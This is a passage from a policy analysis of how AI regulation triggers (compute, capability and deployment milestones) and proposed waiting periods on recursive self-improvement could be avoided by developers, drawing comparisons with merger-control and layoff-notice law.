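A trigger has to allow for staged release, in which a developer gives partners access to a model before releasing it generally. If a rule required notice and a long wait when the first partner got access, it would penalize a cautious developer, who might skip the partner stage or describe the partners as evaluators. If the rule applied only at general release, a developer could sell a powerful model to 50 large customers for a year and call it a trial.

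Executive Order 14409, which followed the Mythos announcement, deals with this by giving the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Google said Carbon went through the government's voluntary testing before release, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a summary of Google's post. Had Google allowed the full 30 days before the defenders got Carbon, officials would have had it from 28 September, 43 days before general release. The defenders' 13 days would have extended the government's time instead of using it up. But the order doesn't cover use inside the developer's own company.

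First internal use is hard to define because a company can introduce a model gradually. Three engineers might try it in the first week, a whole team in the third and everyone in the sixth. Anthropic recently delayed the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The word "full" implies that a company can also deploy a model partly.

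Testing makes the deployment date even harder to determine. Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 real faults in its training software to see how many it can repair. The model repairs 70, and the engineers keep the repairs. The developer can call this an evaluation, but the repairs also improve the software that will train the next model. A rule could define deployment by whether the company keeps the model's output. That would be clear from the company's own records, but outsiders would need access to see them.

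### When Amodei's waiting period would start

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would apply from these earlier steps (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It would require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block internal use as well as commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

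Amodei also proposed a "waiting period" to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to help build the next generation. Amodei described a range, from models that write code for filtering data, which companies have used for years, to models that build their successors without human involvement. Fully automated development is not yet possible but could be soon, and Amodei considers it dangerous. To separate the two, a law would at first bar companies for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

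A waiting period doesn't itself require a firm to notify anyone, but an agency can't lengthen the period unless it knows that it has begun. To work, the proposal would need a notice duty and a starting point for the period. Amodei doesn't name a starting point in the passage that describes the period. Anthropic's own version, a voluntary experiment, lasts 14 days and begins "after training" any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Until it ends, the company will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge in full.

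The model finished its three stages of training on 1 March, 1 May and 20 May, so "after training" could mean after any of those dates.

| If training ends with | 14-day wait ends | 60-day wait ends | 90-day wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 1 March | 15 March | 30 April | 30 May |
| Reasoning training, 1 May | 15 May | 30 June | 30 July |
| Safety training, 20 May | 3 June | 19 July | 18 August |

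If the 60 days started after pre-training, they would end one day before the reasoning training finished, so the wait would barely delay the developer. A developer would therefore benefit from an early end date for training, unlike Vanderbilt, which benefited from a late end date for its employees' jobs. Read literally, Anthropic's pledge also doesn't cover using an unfinished version of a model during training, though the company may not intend that.

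The phrase "advances the frontier" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the whole industry, a company whose rival had just released a stronger model could use its own new model without waiting, much as OpenAI could call GPT-4.1 less than frontier. If it refers to the company's own best model, the wait would apply more often. Amodei's proposed law avoids the phrase but depends on "significantly greater capabilities", which are also difficult to measure. A company would also have to decide which work counts as improving future models. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, serves both safety and capability.

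Small updates could undo most of the effect of a waiting period. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the wait covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. If it covered only large jumps, a developer that improved its models in small steps might never have to wait.

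Even without such avoidance, the wait slows research only modestly, because work continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from Lifland's organisation to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two estimates share a model, so their rough agreement adds little confidence. Häggström multiplied 14 days by six generations of models to get 84 days, and called the pledge inadequate.

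Amodei responds that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributed the shorter 14-day period to competition and investors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has separately postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that this delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

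But a 60-day wait would also give officials time to examine a model before its developer used it for the work that worries them most. Fourteen days is less than half the maximum that the executive order allows for government access, and Anthropic's pledge doesn't commit it to tell the government when the 14 days begin.

In merger law, the waiting period begins when the agencies receive the parties' filing, so a firm that files late only delays its own deal. Similarly, if a developer's 60 days began when it notified the agency that a model was ready, the developer would gain nothing by arguing about when training ended. It could still notify the agency before the model had most of its abilities, unless more than a set amount of further training restarted the 60 days.

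## Rules that make avoidance harder, and how the three triggers compare

Starting the waiting period when the developer itself files is one of several changes that make avoidance less worthwhile. Legislators have tried most of them in laws on layoffs, mergers or polluting plants. In the inequality $R + pP < N$, a change can raise the cost of restructuring ($R$), raise the expected penalty ($pP$) or lower the cost of giving notice ($N$).

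### Adding up related steps

An employer can avoid the 90-day rule for layoffs by waiting until day 91. Waiting is less effective under European merger law, which counts deals between the same two parties within two years as one, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide. If a buyer bought five factories from one seller, one every four months, the last purchase would come 16 months after the first, so officials would count all five together. Steps that depend on one another and leave the same buyer in control also count as one merger, and the buyer needs clearance before the first step.

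A broad rule leads to disputes about which events should be treated as one. In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed appeals by German municipal energy companies against the Commission's clearance of an asset swap between E.ON and RWE. The law firm Willkie reads the judgments as guidance on when linked deals need one filing and when they need several.

A fixed period would be a poor choice for AI models. Suppose a developer had to give notice whenever further training added 15 per cent to a model's compute, and it issued an update every two weeks that added 2 per cent. At most seven updates fit into 90 days, adding 14 per cent, so a rule that counted only the compute added in the past 90 days would never require notice. A rule that counted all the compute added since the last notice would require it at the eighth update, in the sixteenth week. The developer would then file about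 three times a year, sometimes for small fixes that officials did not need to know about.

### Asking why the firm did it

US merger law disregards steps that firms take to avoid a filing and applies the filing rules to the substance of the deal. The EPA's sham-permit doctrine depends on what a plant's owner intended from the start. Neither rule has a fixed period, such as 90 days, that a firm can wait out. But officials have to find evidence of motive, and deals still cluster just below the US merger threshold.

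Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business shows that an authority can sometimes act without proving motive. In the United States, the companies paid $5 million in a case about a device for avoidance. In Europe, the Commission fined Canon €28 million in 2019 for "gun-jumping", which means failing to notify a deal or carrying it out before clearance. Gun-jumping depends on what a company did and when, and contracts usually show both.

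A purpose test would do little about distillation, because any developer can say, usually truthfully, that it wanted a cheaper model. It would work better on a training run approved in stages. If a developer approved a base run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP while its budget already included another 3 × 10^25 for later training, the budget would prove that it had split the run to stay under the threshold. A law could also make the developer prove that it had an ordinary reason whenever its total came within, say, 10 per cent of the threshold, much as the WARN Act makes employers prove that two layoffs had separate causes.

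### Call-in powers and the Illumina/Grail case

Europe's merger authorities have used call-in powers, which let them demand notice of deals below the threshold, often enough to show the benefits and drawbacks of such powers.

In September 2020 Illumina, a US genetic analysis company, announced that it would buy Grail, which was developing blood tests for cancer. Grail had no turnover anywhere, so the deal met no European threshold and the companies did not notify any European authority. After receiving a complaint, the European Commission invited national authorities to refer the deal to it. France did, and five other countries joined the request. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022. In 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million, its largest fine for gun-jumping, because Illumina had completed the purchase before the Commission finished its review.

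The Court of Justice of the European Union undid all of this in September 2024. It ruled that a national authority cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review itself, according to the Court's press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). The Court called thresholds "an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty", and said that firms must be able to tell easily whether they need a review. By then the Commission had looked at more than 100 deals below the thresholds in three years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illumina Grail*.

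National governments have since taken over much of the work, because a country with its own call-in power can still refer a deal. *Catch Me If You Can Part II*, a mid-2026 review by the law firm Weil, counts nine EU countries with such powers, plus Iceland and Norway. An Irish official said in June that another 12 EU countries were due to get them, the news service MLex reported. Denmark first used its power in August 2025, when it called in Uber's completed purchase of a taxi company. The next day it ordered a medical supplier to notify its planned purchase of a competitor.

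In 2024 Italy used its call-in power to refer Nvidia's planned $700 million purchase of the AI start-up Run:ai to the Commission. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions, but Nvidia still went to court. In its application, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, it objected to "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". The court heard the case in March 2026. By June it had not ruled, and the Commission had accepted no further referral of this kind.

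Nvidia's complaint has some merit. Chambers describes companies that cannot file a deal even if they want to, because it meets no threshold, but risk a review if they complete it. AI developers in the United States may already be in a similar position. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

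A time limit gives firms more certainty, but a firm can outlast it. In 2024 Vanderlande agreed to buy Siemens Logistics, a maker of baggage-handling systems. When the German authority objected, the parties restructured the deal so that it needed no German filing, and completed it everywhere except the United States in May 2025. A rival lobbied the Commission to intervene. In 2026 the Commission refused a referral from Portugal because the parties had carried out the deal more than a year earlier, although Portugal and Spain could continue their own reviews.

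In both cases, competitors or others outside the deal pressed officials to act. Competitors and customers can complain about an AI model only once they know of it, usually after release. A call-in then can't recover weights that people have downloaded. The European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP has the same weakness.

A German order of November 2025 avoids most of these problems by requiring one company, Remondis, to notify all its future mergers in waste management, whatever their size. Remondis knows exactly what it has to do, and officials don't have to rely on others to learn about each deal. An AI authority could issue a similar order to a developer whose models kept coming in just below a threshold.

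### Duties attached to the company

Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, has co-written an alternative, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which would regulate large developers instead of particular models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

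A covered company couldn't avoid the duty by distilling a small model, dividing a training run or calling a release a preview, because the duty would apply to all its work. It could try to split into subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, for example in banking and labour law, and that the split would be obvious in an industry where only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

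Firms do avoid company thresholds, as those in France that reported 49 employees show. A developer just above the $1 billion threshold could book some research as product engineering. But one that really cut its research to get below the threshold would probably fall behind its rivals, which is much worse for a firm than trimming a merger bid.

The bigger difficulty is that company thresholds can leave out important developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against general thresholds such as headcount, because a small firm can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. A threshold based on AI spending would exclude the huge firm but could still miss the small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

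California's SB 53 uses company size differently. Most of its requirements apply only to developers that pass both the compute and the revenue threshold, so the revenue test exempts some developers without adding any (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A proposal in Lawfare goes further than Ball and Ramakrishnan's, with a government-supervised industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

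### Reports on fixed dates

Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what covered companies should have to do, but one of their examples is a duty to report regularly. Each report would disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models the company was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whatever it called the decision.

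When reports are due on fixed dates, a company's silence is informative, which it isn't under an ordinary trigger. If every covered company has to file each quarter, even just to state that it has nothing to declare, anyone with the list of companies can spot a missing report, and a company that hides a model has to sign a false one. Few firms that would restructure a training run to avoid a rule would also lie to a government in writing. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk in California, New York and Illinois come close to this, but they cover only the assessments a company has made.

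With quarterly reports, a government may not learn of a model until after it goes on sale. A report filed on 31 March need not mention a model that finishes training in April and goes on sale on 15 June, and the next report comes on 30 June. Monthly reports would cut the longest delay to about a month but triple the paperwork. Requiring firms to report major decisions between reports would close the gap, but someone would have to define "major".

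### Lower thresholds with lighter duties

An authority can also set a lower threshold and ask for less information from firms that pass only that one. SB 53 does this with revenue. Developers that pass the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold publish a shorter transparency report. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend using such tiers more widely in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California report.

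A rule could require developers that plan to pass 10^25 FLOP to send a one-page form with the expected compute and release date, and impose the full duties only at 10^26. A developer could still hold its run at 9.5 × 10^25 to escape the full duties, but officials would know about the model. The forms would also provide data on the number of runs on both sides of the upper threshold, which researchers now lack when they look for bunching.

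Officials would have to process many more forms, and the number would grow as computing got cheaper. Arnold and Bernardo consider regular updating perhaps the most important part of any AI law, and note that California's vetoed SB 1047 provided for almost no updating. They suggest a purpose clause that confines updates to, for example, the most advanced models, so that an agency can't extend the law to everyday chatbots. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can change its thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Frequent updates also limit how long a firm can benefit from staying below a particular threshold.

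### Larger penalties and protected insiders

EU merger law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for carrying out a purchase before notifying it, and the Court of Justice later cut the fine to €115.5 million.

Suppose that giving notice would cost an AI developer $3 million, mostly in expected delay, that restructuring would cost it nothing, and that the authority would successfully challenge the restructuring 3 per cent of the time. The fine would have to exceed $100 million before the developer preferred to give notice. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million under SB 53, $60 million under the EU AI Act and $200 million under a merger-style rule. But if splitting a run is lawful, the chance of a successful challenge is zero, so larger penalties work only alongside a rule,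 such as aggregation or a purpose test, that makes some restructuring unlawful. A large penalty also has little effect if the authority has no power over the activity, as Illumina's annulled fine shows.

Employees can raise $p$, because they know why a company divided a run or postponed a test. California's SB 53 depends heavily on them. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

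SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations. However, the California report found that many whistleblower laws cover only breaches of the law, and a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may break none. Avoidance is lawful by definition, so under such laws an engineer who revealed that a company had split a run to escape notice could lose her job without remedy. The report suggests protecting good-faith disclosures of risk more broadly, though companies would reasonably worry that these would also reveal trade secrets.

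### One release under three triggers

A hypothetical developer reserves chips on 1 November 2026 for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, of which 9 × 10^25 is the base run and the rest is reasoning training. Training ends on 31 January 2027. Twenty partner companies get the model on 1 March, the public gets a "preview" on 5 April, general release follows on 10 June, and an update with new tools arrives on 15 August. The table shows how three hypothetical rules would apply to the model, first with no avoidance and then with the avoidance tactic that works best against each rule.

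| Trigger | Rule | Notice due without avoidance | Move | Notice due after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^26 FLOP | 15 November 2026 | Splitting: approve the base run first and the reasoning training on 10 January | 24 January 2027 |
| Capability | Within two weeks of a test in which the model breaks into at least 25 of 50 networks | 15 February 2027, after a test on 1 February | Timing: run the test on 20 May | 3 June 2027 |
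| Milestone | 30 days before deployment | 30 January 2027 | Relabelling: call the partners "evaluators" and the preview "experimental" | 11 May 2027 |

The developer delays the compute notice by ten weeks, but it still arrives five weeks before any partner has the model. The capability notice comes three months after the partners got access and two months after the public did. The milestone notice comes five weeks after the public got access. SB 53's definition of deployment would recover some of that time, because the preview would count whatever the developer called it. Notice would then be due on 6 March, or on 30 January if the partners were really customers.

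The developer could also avoid some notices altogether. If it kept the large model in-house and sold a distilled version trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute rule would never require notice of the product. If it gave the model only three attempts at each network and the model got into 24, the capability rule would not apply either. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive to test less perverse, because the public depends on developers to look for dangerous abilities.

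The August update shows a different weakness. Suppose it adds 10^25 FLOP of training and raises the test score from 30 to 38. The model had passed both thresholds months earlier, so neither the compute rule nor the capability rule requires a second notice. A milestone rule that covered substantial updates would require notice by 16 July, unless the developer split the improvements into five small updates.

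### Each trigger against splitting, relabelling and timing

| Trigger | Splitting | Relabelling | Timing | Remedies that help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Approve a run in stages, or train separate models and combine them | Leave data generation or a teacher model out of the total | Little room, because developers reserve chips early | Adding up all training; counting teacher models |
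| Capability | Spread an ability over several models or tools that work together | Test with little effort, or define the ability narrowly | Test late | A fixed test date and procedure; outside testers |
| Milestone | Let partners in by stages, or issue many small updates | "Experimental", "preview", "evaluator" | Use the model in-house first, or never leave preview | Broad definition of access; running total of updates; clock that starts at filing |

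The California report compares possible thresholds by how early and how easily they can be measured, and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute can be known earliest, since a developer can estimate it before training, but outsiders need the developer's or a cloud company's records to check it. Test results come later, but outsiders with access to the model can repeat the tests. Outsiders can easily see a public release, though not the private uses before it. The report also warns about rules that let each company decide whether it is covered. Earlier AI policy in New York did this, and few companies complied.

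Firms can avoid every trigger in the table in some way, so a regulator has to choose which kind of avoidance it can best tolerate. A compute trigger gives the earliest notice of a developer's largest models but can miss small ones. A capability trigger can cover small models, but the developer largely controls when it applies. Milestone triggers give the clearest dates once a model leaves the company, but they need another test to exclude student projects.

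### Combining the triggers

Arnold and Bernardo recommend compute as a first filter and capability tests as the second step. A milestone can then fix the date. The result might be a rule with these steps:

1. A developer that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, sends a short form for each new model.
2. It tests each of these models by a procedure that the authority has set, including the number of attempts.
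3. If the model passes the capability threshold, the developer files a full notice and waits 30 days before giving anyone outside the company access, apart from testers it has named to the authority.

The invented developer would send its form in November. If it tested the model and filed on 1 February, partners could have the model on 3 March, two days later than planned. If it put off the test until 20 May, it would delay its own launch, because no partner could have the model before 19 June. The distilled version, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would also need a short form, and the tests would determine whether it needed a full notice. The spending test would matter only for models below 10^25 FLOP.

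Whether a law requires all of its conditions or any one of them matters as much as which conditions it picks. Suppose a compute test and a capability test each miss 20 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly cover 10 per cent of the harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A rule that requires both conditions catches 64 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly covers 10 of every 1,000 harmless ones. A rule that requires either one catches 96 per cent but wrongly covers 190 of every 1,000. It is also harder to avoid, because a developer has to stay outside both conditions instead of just one. Real errors won't be independent, since a small distilled model may well escape both the compute test and a superficial capability test.

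Using compute as a first filter works like a rule that requires both, so the combined design misses the same models that the filter misses. Caputo (2025) warns that as progress depends less on pre-training, regulators lose their rough forecast of what a model will be able to do. A small firm that trains a dangerous biology model with 10^24 FLOP would pass through all three steps unnoticed unless the authority learned of the model and had the power to call it in. Internal use falls outside step 3, so only the short form and any regular reports would cover the months when a developer uses its own model to do research. Tests miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Unless the authority inspects records, it relies on the developer for the compute total, the spending figure and the date of first access.

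### The case against tighter rules

Every remedy that catches more avoidance also brings in more unneeded notices. The California report notes that broad criteria in other reporting systems have sometimes made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones. Thousands of the notices employers sent for 2001 matched no layoff that the WARN Act appeared to cover. Those notices made little work for the states, which mostly had to offer help to workers, but an AI office that had to judge the danger of every model would find extra notices harder to handle. At its recent pace of a new model every two weeks, Google alone would send about 26 short forms a year.

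Small developers would bear a higher cost relative to their size. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid over-burdening start-ups, and the final law set it at $500 million. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that compute thresholds spare small developers automatically, because the largest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Lowering the compute threshold weakens that protection. Arnold and Bernardo suggest releasing developers from the rules later, for example if a model has not contributed to any serious risk after months of use.

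Early notice also creates a risk of theft, because a form that gives a developer's compute and launch date six months ahead would interest competitors, investors and foreign governments. The California report argues that developers can share sensitive commercial information with a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure, but that is a demanding condition. Asking only for compute and dates at the first stage limits what a leak could reveal, though it also limits what officials learn.

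The most direct objection to these rules is that they are unnecessary if notice is cheap, because a firm has no reason to restructure when $N$ is close to zero. That is probably right about the form itself, but $N$ also includes the cost of whatever may follow. Suppose the form costs $20,000 to prepare, the model will earn $2 million a day, and notice carries a 5 per cent chance of a 30-day delay. The expected cost of delay is $3 million, 150 times the cost of the form. A developer that has seen the government hold back a rival's model may put the chance much higher than 5 per cent.

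Governments can keep $N$ low by promising that notice alone will never delay a release. The EU has come close to this, since its notification has no waiting period, although any model in the class still faces testing and risk-reduction duties. A government that made the promise would have fewer developers to pursue, but it would need another legal power to stop a model if a notice gave it reason to.
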